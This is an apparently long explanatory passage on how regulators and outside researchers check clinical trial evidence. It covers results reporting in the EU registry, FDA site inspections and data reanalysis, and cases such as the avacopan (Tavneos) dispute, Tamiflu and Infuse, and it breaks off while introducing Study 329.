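The European Union imposes a similar duty and has had similar trouble enforcing it. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, sponsors must post a summary of results and a version for lay readers on the EU's trial registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), normally within a year of the trial's end.

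The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs this registry but does not enforce the rules on sponsors. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) explains that member states authorise and supervise trials in their own territory, while the European Commission makes sure countries implement the regulation properly. The power to punish a sponsor therefore rests with 30 national regulators, including those of a few non-EU countries that follow the same rules.

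The first study of the new registry came out in spring 2026, and Bruckner summarised his team's findings in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Of the first 234 trials due to report, sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The team also found 47 documents, uploaded as results, that omitted the number of participants, the data on a primary outcome, or both. In some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients.

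Bruckner founded TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, so he is not neutral in this dispute. But his test was lenient. Citeline, which sells compliance services to sponsors, notes in *CTIS results in the spotlight* that his team checked only two of the 24 items a scientific summary must contain. A stricter check would have found more violations.

In June, 20 health groups led by Health Action International (2026) wrote to EMA's management board, asking for reminders to sponsors, public compliance data, quality checks on uploaded documents, a clear procedure for extensions, and published figures on progress. EMA's reply of July 2 described new email reminders and a tool that lets national regulators see which results are late. EMA promised to publish figures by the end of the year and said member states were considering further measures, but it did not mention fines.

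EMA had reason to expect reminders to help. Mondaq's *Clinical Trials Regulation In Ireland And The EU* says that reminders in 2025 substantially increased the number of posted results, though some sponsors still did not comply.

The promised figures came early. Bruckner (2026) wrote in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* on November 17 that, by EMA's latest count, fewer than 10% of trials due to report results had not done so. A few months earlier, his team had put the figure at 42%.

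Some of that fall may be real, because sponsors had received reminders and many more trials had come due. But the two counts also measure different things. Bruckner's team treated a document without basic data as a failure to report, and regulators do not appear to check what the documents contain. If all 47 empty or incomplete documents were among the 98 failures, counting only uploads would have found 51 missing (22%) in the same set of trials. A dashboard built by a team in Poland gives another rate, and Bruckner suspects it differs because outsiders can't see which sponsors have received extensions.

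The United States checks submitted results better than Europe does. Staff at the National Library of Medicine review each submission before accepting it, and often send it back more than once, whereas in Europe the sponsor's first upload becomes the public version. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* puts the cost of the US review at up to $14.5 million a year.

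National regulators can legally punish sponsors that don't report results, but Citeline found that none had yet done so for a trial in the new registry. One regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify its overdue trials, but EMA's new tool has since fixed that problem. In November, Bruckner still found no sign of any further step, such as a formal warning letter, for sponsors that ignore the reminders.

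## Checking that the data are real

Registration and posted results let outsiders see what a company planned and what it reports finding, but they don't show whether the data are real. If a doctor invented half of her patients, the table on ClinicalTrials.gov would look like any other. To detect this, someone has to check the records that doctors and nurses made at the time: hospital charts, laboratory reports, signed consent forms, appointment books and counts of returned pills.

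### Checks while the trial is running

The *investigator*, the doctor in charge of a trial site, signs a commitment to follow the protocol, obtain consent, report harms to the sponsor and keep records that FDA can inspect. Staff at the site copy each patient's results from the chart into the sponsor's electronic forms.

The sponsor must monitor the sites. Its own employees, or those of a contract research organisation, visit the clinics and compare the forms with the charts. They see far more records than any regulator does, but they work for a company that wants the trial to finish. At the Institute of Medicine's 1999 workshop, FDA officials described six investigators who had committed serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. The officials thought adequate monitoring should have caught most of the violations, yet no sponsor had reported any of the six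 to FDA. The sponsors had dropped the data but let the investigators keep working, and the rules at the time did not require them to tell anyone.

Large trials often also have an independent *data monitoring committee*, a small group of doctors and statisticians who look at the results by treatment group while the sponsor and the investigators remain blinded. The committee can recommend stopping the trial early because the drug is clearly working or is doing harm. The sponsor chooses and pays the members, but they see the results before it does, which makes it harder for the company to misdescribe them. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told US health officials that the company might have used outdated data, the officials published the warning, and within days AstraZeneca revised the figure to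 76%.

A monitoring committee works from the sponsor's database, however. It doesn't visit hospitals, and it would probably not notice a carefully invented patient.

### How FDA inspects a site

FDA inspectors visit hospitals to check the marketing application against the original records. They look for measurements that have no laboratory report, and for harms that appear in the chart but not in the database. In the late 1990s, one inspection of an American site took about 70 hours, including preparation and the written report, and cost $7,350.

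The FDA inspects the trial sites that matter most to the result, usually those that enrolled the most patients or contributed most to the drug's apparent benefit. It also follows up reports of misconduct. This makes good use of few inspectors, but because the sites are not a random sample, the findings don't show the overall rate of fraud.

In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, estimated that FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. According to figures from the 1999 workshop, FDA was then making about 350 inspections of investigators a year, and there were more than 30,000 investigators.

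The 1% figure is old, and it makes the check look weaker than it is because many of the sites it counts belonged to trials that never supported an application. Of the 39 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1997, inspectors had checked clinical data for 37. They visited 180 American sites, between two and 13 for each drug. The sponsor of a new drug could therefore expect an inspection, even though inspectors were unlikely to visit any particular clinic.

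If three of a trial's 100 sites are seriously deficient and inspectors visit five sites at random, they have about a 14% chance of visiting at least one of the three. If all the sites are of similar size, the deficient ones hold only about 3% of the patients, so missing them may not change the verdict on the drug. A deficient site that enrolled many patients could change the verdict, so FDA starts with the largest sites.

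### What follows a bad inspection

FDA grades inspections as "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" or "official action indicated". Of 302 inspections of American investigators in 1997, about 40% found no violation, 56% found problems that the investigator could correct, and 3% found major problems. The most common faults were departures from the protocol, flawed consent and poor records. Of the foreign sites FDA inspected that year, 17% had problems serious enough for further action.

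A doctor who commits serious violations may receive a warning letter or agree to restrictions. FDA can also disqualify the doctor from receiving experimental drugs, but in the 1990s this took two to four years, and the doctor could keep running trials in the meantime. Debarment from the drug industry and criminal prosecution were rare.

If FDA finds problems with the data from only one site, its statisticians can remove that site's patients and check whether the drug still shows a benefit. If inspectors find the same problem at several sites, or the sponsor has made false statements, the agency can stop reviewing the application until someone has established which data are valid.

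### Triparanol, telithromycin and Zolgensma

FDA approved triparanol, a cholesterol drug sold as MER/29, in 1960. Its maker, the William S. Merrell Company, had concealed evidence that the drug harmed laboratory animals, and patients who took it developed cataracts and lost their hair. FDA learned of the concealment by luck, when the husband of a former Merrell technician mentioned to an FDA inspector in his carpool that she had been told to falsify the record of a monkey study. Inspectors visited the company's laboratories in April 1962 and found that the notebooks did not match the application. Merrell withdrew the drug that month, and the company and three of its scientists later pleaded no contest to criminal charges.

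FDA's inspection of a trial site for telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek, worked as intended, but the agency then made poor use of what it found. FDA had asked the maker, Aventis, for a large safety study because of worries about the drug's effect on the liver. Study 3014 enrolled about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 sites. In 2002 FDA inspected the site that had enrolled the most patients, a practice in Alabama with more than 400, and found evidence of fraud. The doctor who ran the practice pleaded guilty and went to prison. A monitor who had visited the site for Aventis's contractor later told Congress that she had raised suspicions before the inspection.

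Inspectors found serious problems at other sites too. Yet in January 2003 FDA presented the study to its outside advisers without mentioning the problems, citing an ongoing criminal investigation. It approved the drug in 2004, saying it relied on reports from countries where the drug was already in use, not on Study 3014. After cases of liver failure, FDA withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses in 2007.

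AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, itself told FDA about manipulated data on Zolgensma, its gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants, but only after the therapy was approved. The company had learned by mid-March 2019 of allegations that staff had manipulated data from the mouse tests it used to compare batches. FDA approved the therapy on May 24, and AveXis told the agency on June 28. FDA said that it would have delayed the approval had it known, but that the trials in children were unaffected and the product should stay on the market. Hospital inspections could not have exposed the problem, because the manipulated data came from the company's laboratory.

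In all three cases, somebody had to compare one record with another. Inspectors are good at catching an invented patient or an altered measurement because a forger has to keep many documents consistent, including some held by other people, such as an outside laboratory's reports. Inspectors, like a registry, are poorly placed to catch a biased trial design that everyone carries out honestly, because the patients' charts will match the database.

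### The avacopan dispute

A current dispute about who judged patients' results a second time, and when, falls between these two kinds of problem. FDA wants to withdraw the drug involved, avacopan (sold as Tavneos), but its case does not depend on invented patients or altered hospital charts.

Avacopan treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the blood vessels. ChemoCentryx developed the drug and tested it in one pivotal trial, ADVOCATE, which assigned 331 patients to avacopan or a tapering course of the steroid prednisone. All of the patients also took other drugs that suppress the immune system. A committee of doctors who did not know which treatment each patient received judged whether the patient was in remission at week 26 and whether the remission had lasted to week 52. In 2016, FDA had told ChemoCentryx that it would not consider approval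 unless avacopan beat prednisone at week 52. FDA approved the drug in October 2021, and Amgen bought ChemoCentryx a year later.

FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), a letter of April 27, sets out what the agency believes happened. The contractor running the trial certified that the data were clean, and on November 5, 2019 it locked the database so that nobody could change it. Selected ChemoCentryx staff then saw the results by treatment group. Avacopan had not beaten prednisone at week 52. The p-value was 0.1025, and the trial needed one below 0.05. (Counting only gaps in the drug's favour, that is about 51 in 1,000 against the usual limit of 25.)

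Staff who knew which drug each patient had taken then picked nine patients for a second judgement, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. A blinded doctor judged them again and moved five of the avacopan patients into sustained remission, and the company locked the database a second time on November 20. These five were about 3% of the avacopan group, but they brought the p-value down to 0.0132. The three prednisone patients could not have offset this, because staff had asked for only their week-26 results to be judged again. ChemoCentryx submitted only the second analysis.

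The committee's rules barred changes after the database was locked. FDA also describes one avacopan patient whose week-26 result could not be assessed. For that reason, a company official classed the patient as a treatment failure at a blinded meeting in October. After learning the trial's result, the same official argued that the rule on missing data had been misapplied to that patient.

In December 2020, FDA's reviewers had suspected that someone had written the statistical analysis plan after seeing data, so they asked ChemoCentryx when it had finalised its documents and unblinded the trial. The company's answer mentioned only the lock on November 20. The second judgement came to light through a lawsuit by ChemoCentryx shareholders, whose expert witness described it in a report filed with the court on May 29, 2025. FDA then demanded the documents, and Amgen confirmed the main facts that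 August. The court had dismissed the suit a week earlier without addressing the allegation. Law360's *Judge Gives First OK To $69M ChemoCentryx Deal* reports that investors have since reached a settlement, which a judge has preliminarily approved.

Amgen (2026) replied on July 23 that nobody had manipulated anything. It argues that no clinical data changed, and that the second judgement corrected a handful of errors in applying the trial's rules, including one transcription mistake. Some of the disputed patients had no signs of active disease but had recently taken steroids for another condition, which the trial's rules allowed. Amgen calls it "unfortunate" that ChemoCentryx did not tell FDA, and says it would have handled the matter differently. But it maintains that the application contained no untrue statement and that no regulation required ChemoCentryx to mention the episode. It adds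 that the trial's master file documented the changes, and that FDA has relied on second judgements when approving other drugs.

FDA's argument is stronger, even if all five changes were correct. Staff who start looking for errors because a trial has failed, and who know which patients could change the result, have no reason to look for errors that helped their drug. They would probably not have looked at all if the first analysis had succeeded. Blinding the doctor who made the new judgements does not remove this bias, because it came from the choice of patients to send him. Giving only the date of the second lock in answer to a question about unblinding also seems misleading.

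Amgen's newer evidence deserves more weight. It paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the whole trial again, blinded. FDA had argued in April that no new review could save the trial, since each further analysis adds a chance of a false positive. That seems too strong for a review in which outsiders judged every patient, rather than searching for favourable changes. But the review found only that avacopan did about as well as prednisone at both dates. As BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request* notes, it did not show that avacopan was better, so it does not meet the condition that FDA set in 2016. Because everyone in the trial was taking other strong drugs, similar results could mean that both treatments work or that neither added much. Amgen replies that a drug which matches prednisone and spares patients months of steroids is valuable.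 That is a reasonable case for a new trial, but a weaker defence of an approval that rested on superiority.

Patients have something to lose whichever way FDA decides. By Amgen's count, 3,500 Americans were taking avacopan in February 2026. FDA's proposal is not based on safety, but the agency notes that patients have suffered serious and sometimes fatal liver injuries. A safety study that FDA required at approval had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients.

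The EMA's review found that ADVOCATE had breached good clinical practice, and the European Commission revoked the approval on August 4, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026). In September the United Kingdom stopped new patients from starting the drug, and it plans to end the drug's authorisation in March 2027, according to BioSpace's *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK as Amgen* (2026). In the United States, Amgen has asked FDA to drop the proposal or hold a hearing before a public advisory committee. The drug remains on sale there, with third-quarter sales of $105 million, and Amgen (2026) said on November 3 that it was still in talks with the agency. By early December FDA had not announced whether it would grant a hearing.

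To find the first analysis, an inspector would have had to examine the sponsor's own files, and would have needed a reason to ask whether the November 20 lock was the only one. Comparing hospital charts with the submitted data would not have revealed it.

### What journal readers learn about inspections

When inspectors find problems in a trial, the doctors who read about it seldom learn of them. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, examined FDA inspection documents from 1998 to 2013 in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015). The FDA had blacked out so much that he could link only some of the inspections to a named trial. He found 57 published trials in which inspectors had reported serious violations at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials.

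Those trials produced 78 journal articles, only three of which mentioned the violations. Seife found no corrections, retractions or expressions of concern about the rest. Many of the conclusions may still have been right, since a large trial's result can hold without the data from one bad site. But readers could not judge that, because they did not know there was a bad site.

ADVOCATE is an exception. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in 2021 but did not retract the paper until June 2026, after FDA had made its allegations public. Two of the paper's authors had asked for the retraction. According to the journal, they had not known that anyone had judged the nine patients again.

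## Reanalysing the participants' records

Even when every hospital chart is genuine, the result still depends on how the company analyses the patients' measurements. A trial in which 400 people fill in four questionnaires at three visits produces 4,800 scores, on top of the doses, blood tests and dates. The clinical study report condenses these data into tables. FDA also asks for the participant-level data, so that its own statisticians can rebuild the tables and check whether other reasonable ways of analysing the data would have changed them.

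### What an FDA statistician does

The sponsor sends two sets of files in standard formats. The raw set contains what the clinics recorded, such as patient 212's answer to question 7 at the third visit. The analysis set contains what the company's statisticians derived from those records, often with one line per patient giving a total score, whether the patient responded, and whether the patient is included in the main analysis.

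The reviewer first traces the analysis files back to the raw ones. If the analysis file lists patient 212 as a responder, that patient's raw scores should show a response at the right week. Mistakes at this stage can reverse a trial's result. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 trial of a self-management programme for people with chronic lung disease. The researchers later discovered that a coding error had swapped the two groups, so the programme they had reported as beneficial was harmful. They retracted their paper ten months after it came out.

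The reviewer then reruns the primary analysis as the statistical analysis plan describes it. If the result matches the company's, the reviewer changes one choice at a time, such as which patients to include, how to handle missing scores or when to measure the outcome. According to Burgwinkel and colleagues, FDA does this routinely for trials that support marketing approval, and its reviews have shown effects changing in size, statistical significance and even direction. One well-known journal article used results from the first six months of treatment to report that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs. The protocol had specified a year, and the regulators' analysis at one year did not confirm the benefit.

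Reviewers also look for trial sites with unusual data. Warning signs include patients with nearly identical readings, blood pressures that always end in zero, visits dated on public holidays, and a benefit far larger than at other sites. Suppose 90 of 200 patients recover on a drug and 70 of 200 on placebo, which gives a p-value of 0.04. If all ten drug patients at one clinic recovered and none of its ten placebo patients did, dropping that clinic raises the p-value to 0.29. The reviewer can't tell whether the clinic's doctor cheated or was lucky, but can send an inspector there first.

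Journal readers seldom see any of this work. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reports that a group of Chinese cancer researchers compared FDA's analyses of three cancer drugs with the published articles. For olaparib, FDA's analysis suggested that prostate cancer patients without a BRCA gene variant might do worse on the drug, and FDA limited the approval to patients with the variant. Readers could not have learned of this possible harm from the article. In the sotorasib trial, patients dropped out at different rates across the groups, and the company prompted new readings of scans that changed an interim result. The journals mentioned the dropouts but not the new readings.

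A reviewer can only reanalyse the data the sponsor submits, though. ChemoCentryx had sent FDA only the second version of the ADVOCATE data, so anyone who reanalysed it would have got the favourable result.

### One trial, three answers

The choice of which patients to count can determine a trial's result. Suppose 200 patients are given a drug and 200 a placebo, and 50 stop taking the drug early while 15 stop taking the placebo. Among those who finish, 66 of 150 respond on the drug and 58 of 185 on the placebo.

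| How the analyst treats patients who dropped out | Response on the drug | Response on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 66 of 150 (44%) | 58 of 185 (31%) | 0.02 |
| Counts them as failures | 66 of 200 (33%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | 0.39 |
| Assumes they responded about as often as placebo patients who finished | 82 of 200 (41%) | 63 of 200 (32%) | 0.048 |

The first row is the least trustworthy, because it breaks the intention-to-treat rule by dropping a quarter of the drug group. The second row keeps all 200 patients in each group and counts the 50 who stopped taking the drug as not recovered. Most reviewers would accept that way of counting if the plan had specified it, since a patient who can't keep taking a drug hasn't been helped by it. A company might object that it is too harsh, because some of the 50 may have recovered after they stopped.

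The third row assumes that dropouts recovered as they might have without treatment, and its result is barely significant. If 15 of the 50 had responded instead of 16, the p-value would be 0.06. In a *tipping-point analysis*, statisticians make the assumption about missing patients less and less favourable until the result is no longer significant, then ask whether the assumption at that point is believable. Here it is plainly believable. The third row also treats guessed outcomes as measured ones, so its p-value understates the true uncertainty.

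A careful reviewer would conclude that the trial had not shown a benefit, and would notice that more than three times as many people stopped taking the drug as stopped taking the placebo.

### Europe's raw-data pilot

EMA's assessors have mostly worked from summaries and clinical study reports. They can question the sponsor's choices and ask it to run another analysis, but *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* explains that the data arrive in a form the assessors can't break down themselves. European law already lets regulators request the underlying records, but they have seldom had the staff or software to use them.

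In September 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer participant-level data with their applications. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of pilot participants, 83% saw some added value for assessing the drug, and 93% saw potential value for choosing which sites to inspect. Assessors said they could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. Pilot participants thought the data helped most with complicated applications and drugs whose benefits and risks were closely balanced. They also found that national agencies were short of statistical programmers and varied widely in experience.

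These are opinions, mostly from people who had chosen to take part, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to have volunteered. The pilot is better evidence that European agencies can do this work than that the work catches bad trials.

The pilot has also stayed small. It had taken in 13 procedures by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026), which calls the pilot successful. For comparison, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, counted 173 medicines, excluding generics, that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019. EMA has extended the pilot, and its *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) scheduled a further report for the last quarter of 2026.

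The larger change depends on a new EU pharmaceutical law, on which the European Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on December 11, 2025. Under the European Commission's original proposal, companies would submit the data with every first application. EMA expects the law to apply from 2028 (*Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*). Until then, European patients depend partly on FDA's reanalysis of the same trials, which FDA does only if the company also applies in the United States.

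### Tamiflu

Study reports can still reveal a great deal, and the dispute over oseltamivir, the influenza drug Roche sells as Tamiflu, was about who could read them. FDA approved the drug in 1999. Governments later stockpiled it for a pandemic, with Britain alone spending about £424 million, partly in the hope that it would keep people out of hospital. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 article, funded by Roche, that pooled ten of the company's trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.7% of those on the drug went into hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo.

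In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. He pointed out that its review of Tamiflu relied on this article, although eight of the article's ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane's reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the data. Roche offered some under a confidentiality agreement that would have forbidden them to disclose that the agreement existed, and the reviewers declined. After the *BMJ* publicised the dispute that December, Roche promised the full study reports but sent only parts of them. EMA released parts of other reports in 2011. Roche handed over the complete reports in 2013, about four years after the first request.

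Jefferson's team published its new review in April 2014, covering 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The team found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the difference disappeared in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. The drug also caused one extra case of vomiting for about every 22 people treated.

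FDA's reviewers, who had the participants' records, had never been convinced that the drug prevented complications. Its US label warned that trials had not shown it to prevent serious bacterial ones. As with the antidepressants, the regulator knew more than the doctors and governments who relied on journals.

The 2014 review did not settle the matter. In 2015 another group, working with an unrestricted grant from Roche, published an analysis of participant-level data from nine trials. It again found fewer admissions among infected patients, 0.6% against 1.7%. The two teams disagreed mainly about whom to count. One reason to count only infected patients is that about a third of the people in the trials did not have influenza, so no antiviral could have helped them. However, the trials identified infection partly by a rise in antibodies after treatment began, and Jefferson's team argued that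 the drug might itself reduce that rise. The infected patients in the drug and placebo groups would then no longer be alike.

Counting every participant seems better for deciding whether to stockpile, because in a pandemic doctors would give the drug to people with a fever and a cough before any test results came back. Even the benefit found by counting only infected people now looks doubtful. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials, counted only infected outpatients, and found no clear reduction in admissions.

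### Two teams, one set of records

Infuse is a bone-growth protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae, in place of bone taken from the patient's hip. After doctors disputed the published accounts of its harms, including a possible risk of cancer, its maker Medtronic agreed in August 2011 to give Yale University its trial data. Yale passed the records of 2,091 patients in 17 trials to two experienced teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* that each team wrote its own protocol and deposited it with Yale. The teams did not communicate with each other and could put questions to Medtronic only through Yale's coordinator.

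York pooled the different kinds of spinal surgery. Oregon analysed them separately and found enough data on only two.

| Compared with a bone graft | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of successful fusion at two years | 14% higher (3% to 25% higher) | 5% higher for one operation (12% lower to 24% higher); 16% higher for the other (4% lower to 41% higher) |
| Risk of cancer at two years | No figure | 3.45 times (1.98 to 6.00) |
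| Risk of cancer up to four years | 1.98 times (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 times (0.84 to 3.95) |

The ranges in brackets show the values that are reasonably compatible with the data. York reported that Infuse improved fusion, and Oregon reported no consistent difference. Yet Oregon's figure for the second operation is slightly higher than York's overall figure. It was not statistically significant because Oregon divided the patients into smaller groups, which made each comparison less certain. On cancer, the two teams' four-year estimates are nearly the same, and Oregon's alarming figure comes from an earlier date that York did not report. Oregon urged caution because the cancers were of different types.

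The two teams' conclusions differed more than their numerical results. York thought the reduction in pain was too small to matter to patients and the cancer evidence was inconclusive, and wanted surgeons to explain the trade-offs. Oregon found it "difficult to identify clear indications" for using the product. Both positions are defensible. If there had been only one reanalysis, readers would have seen one position without learning that an equally competent team could reach the other. Regulators can't often afford two teams, but this case suggests treating any one reanalysis, including FDA's, as an informed opinion.

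### How often the conclusion changes

For *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues at Stanford searched the medical literature up to March 2014 for articles that reanalysed a published trial's participant-level data to answer the same question. They found only 37 reanalyses, of which 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original trial's about which patients, or how many, doctors should treat. The analysts had most often changed the statistical method or the definition of the outcome.

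John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, told Conger (2014), in *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, that the high proportion of changed conclusions may partly be an artefact, because a reanalysis that only confirms the original is hard to publish. The study therefore can't show that a third of all trials would reach different conclusions if reanalysed.

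Who did the reanalysis also matters. At least one of the original authors took part in 32 of the 37 cases, and only five were entirely independent. Of the 13 changed conclusions, nine favoured treating more patients and one favoured treating fewer. Some of those changes may be sound, but a team that reanalyses its own data with a new method is as free to find an answer it likes as a company that picks its outcome late.

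Studies that start from a list of trials, rather than from published reanalyses, give less worrying results. Siebert and colleagues drew 62 main trials at random from EMA's files and asked the sponsors for the data. They received usable data for ten, and an analyst who had not seen the results reanalysed each of those trials from its protocol. The reanalyses confirmed all ten results. But ten is a small sample, and if one trial in four were wrong, all ten would still be sound about 6% of the time. The larger problem is the 52 trials without usable data, because sponsors with untidy results have the least reason to respond.

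*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) examined trials from two journals that require authors to share data. According to *The academic impact of Open Science*, the team obtained data for 17 of 37 trials and could reproduce the results of 14. Outsiders therefore couldn't check most of the trials, but the calculations were usually right in those they could check.

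### How outsiders get the data

Outsiders can get study reports more easily than participants' records. EMA has released documents on request since 2010, and in 2014 it promised to publish the clinical reports behind new applications. It suspended publication when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted in 2023. Under the same policy, EMA planned to release participant-level data as a second step, but it had still set no date when Siebert and colleagues wrote in 2022.

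Health Canada, the country's health ministry, refused to give Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, clinical reports on several products unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. A federal court ruled against the ministry in 2018, and the ministry began publishing such reports in 2019.

The United States has the most data but shares it least readily. FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves but not the underlying records. The law professors Morten and Kapczynski argue in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021) that the agency could publish safety and effectiveness data without new legislation. They cite later research that found signs of heart risks from the painkiller Vioxx in data that FDA had held for nearly three and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug.

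Researchers who want participants' records mostly get them from the companies. Drug makers' trade associations committed in 2013 to sharing them, and many companies now list trials on portals such as Vivli and Yale's. A researcher submits a proposal and signs a *data-use agreement*, a contract that typically limits the work to the approved question and forbids any attempt to identify patients. By November 2019 three such portals held about 8,000 trials. Siebert and colleagues traced 88 publications to them, of which three were reanalyses, including one of Study 329, an antidepressant trial in teenagers. Most researchers evidently want the data for new questions, since checking other people's results seldom advances a career.

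Journals have had less success. Since July 2018, journals that follow the ICMJE's rules have required every trial report to state whether its authors will share data. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, looked at 487 trials in three leading journals. For 334 of them, the researchers said they would share data, but anonymised records were publicly available on a journal's website for only two.

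### Privacy, trade secrets and hostile reanalysis

Companies and some researchers give three main reasons for holding records back. Privacy is the most serious. Removing names is not enough when a trial of a rare disease has two patients from one small town, and medical records are hard to make private again once they are public. But data-use agreements and secure computers address most of this risk, because the analyst never needs to publish the records. When Burgwinkel and colleagues had five teams reanalyse a German rectal cancer trial, their paper omitted analyses that used the riskier variables. Most of the teams still reproduced the main finding. Privacy justifies controlling access to records, but it is a poor reason to withhold study reports, because an editor can black out the few passages about individuals.

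The commercial objection is that rivals could learn from a company's trials, or use its data to win approval in another country. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor who favours disclosure, told Craven that companies gave FDA their data to get a product approved, not expecting the agency to publish it. US law also makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets. Morten and Kapczynski reply that FDA can protect real secrets, such as how a factory makes the drug, while releasing the evidence that it works and is safe. They would apply the rule mainly to future approvals and have companies supply the redacted versions. This seems persuasive, at least for study reports, since Europe and Canada publish them and companies still seek approval there. It is less clear that companies could share every participant's record with a rival without commercial harm, which is another argument for agreements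 that restrict how the data are used.

The last worry is that people with a grudge or a competing product will rework the data until they get the answer they want. The investigators who ran PACE, a British trial of talking therapy and graded exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome, believe this happened to them. Critics obtained the data, applied an earlier version of the scoring and found no benefit. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the investigators reply that the critics had no clear plan fixed in advance, left out one of the four groups, and made the results statistically insignificant by multiplying the p-values by five or six when multiplying by two would have been appropriate.

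The point about multiplying is fair, because a harsh enough correction will eliminate almost any finding. The objection to the scoring is weaker, because the investigators had changed their own method along the way and readers could reasonably ask what the original would have shown, though the investigators had published that analysis too and said that the relative effects were similar.

Secrecy would not have resolved this argument. Regulators make companies choose their methods before seeing the results, and this works just as well for critics. Siebert and colleagues had a journal review their protocol before they requested any data, and recorded an analysis plan for each trial. A portal's operators could require the same of every applicant, so that a biased reanalyst would at least have to choose the method before seeing the results.

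## Finding harms that the company's summary leaves out

Checking a drug's benefit is fairly straightforward, because the protocol says in advance which outcome will be measured and when. Nobody can list every harm in advance, so someone has to notice each one, name it and decide whether it happened within the period that counts. The burden of proof also shifts. A company fails if its trial is too small to show a benefit, but if the trial is too small to show a harm, the company can say that the difference was not significant.

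### Why a trial can miss a harm

Sponsors choose a trial's size so that it can detect the drug's benefit. In the earlier example, about 230 patients in each group were enough to detect a rise in recovery from 45% to 60% nine times in ten. Suppose the drug also doubles the rate of a serious side effect, from 2% to 4%. Detecting that increase nine times in ten would take about 1,500 patients in each group. With 230, the trial would produce around nine cases on the drug and five on placebo, a difference that often arises by chance.

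Some harms never appear in the trial. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how common such a harm could be. If none of n patients suffers it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n patients avoid the harm is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if none of 1,500 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 500. At that rate, the company could truthfully report no cases in the trial, yet the drug would cause liver failure in about 2,000 of the first million people to take it.

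The rule works for events that rarely happen without the drug. Heart attacks and suicidal thoughts also happen to people who don't take it, so a reviewer has to compare the groups, and the comparison depends on how people recorded and counted the events.

### From the patient's words to the company's table

A patient tells the trial doctor that something is wrong, and the doctor writes it on a *case report form*, the record the clinic keeps for the company. Someone copies the entry into a database. A coder translates the doctor's words into a standard term from a dictionary, so that a computer doesn't count "felt jumpy" and "couldn't sit still" as different problems. The dictionary sorts the terms into groups such as heart problems or stomach problems. The company's statisticians count the terms, and whoever writes the journal article decides which counts to print.

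This coding is necessary, and FDA and most companies now use the same dictionary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). But a coder can pick a vague term, split one problem across several terms, or group a serious event with minor ones such as headaches. These choices are hard to notice from the final table alone.

### Study 329

The best-documented case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the United States). SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. Between 1994 and 1997 it enrolled 275 depressed teenagers and assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo. The company first planned for 100 patients in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference on a depression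 scale, but it did not calculate how many patients it would need to detect harms.

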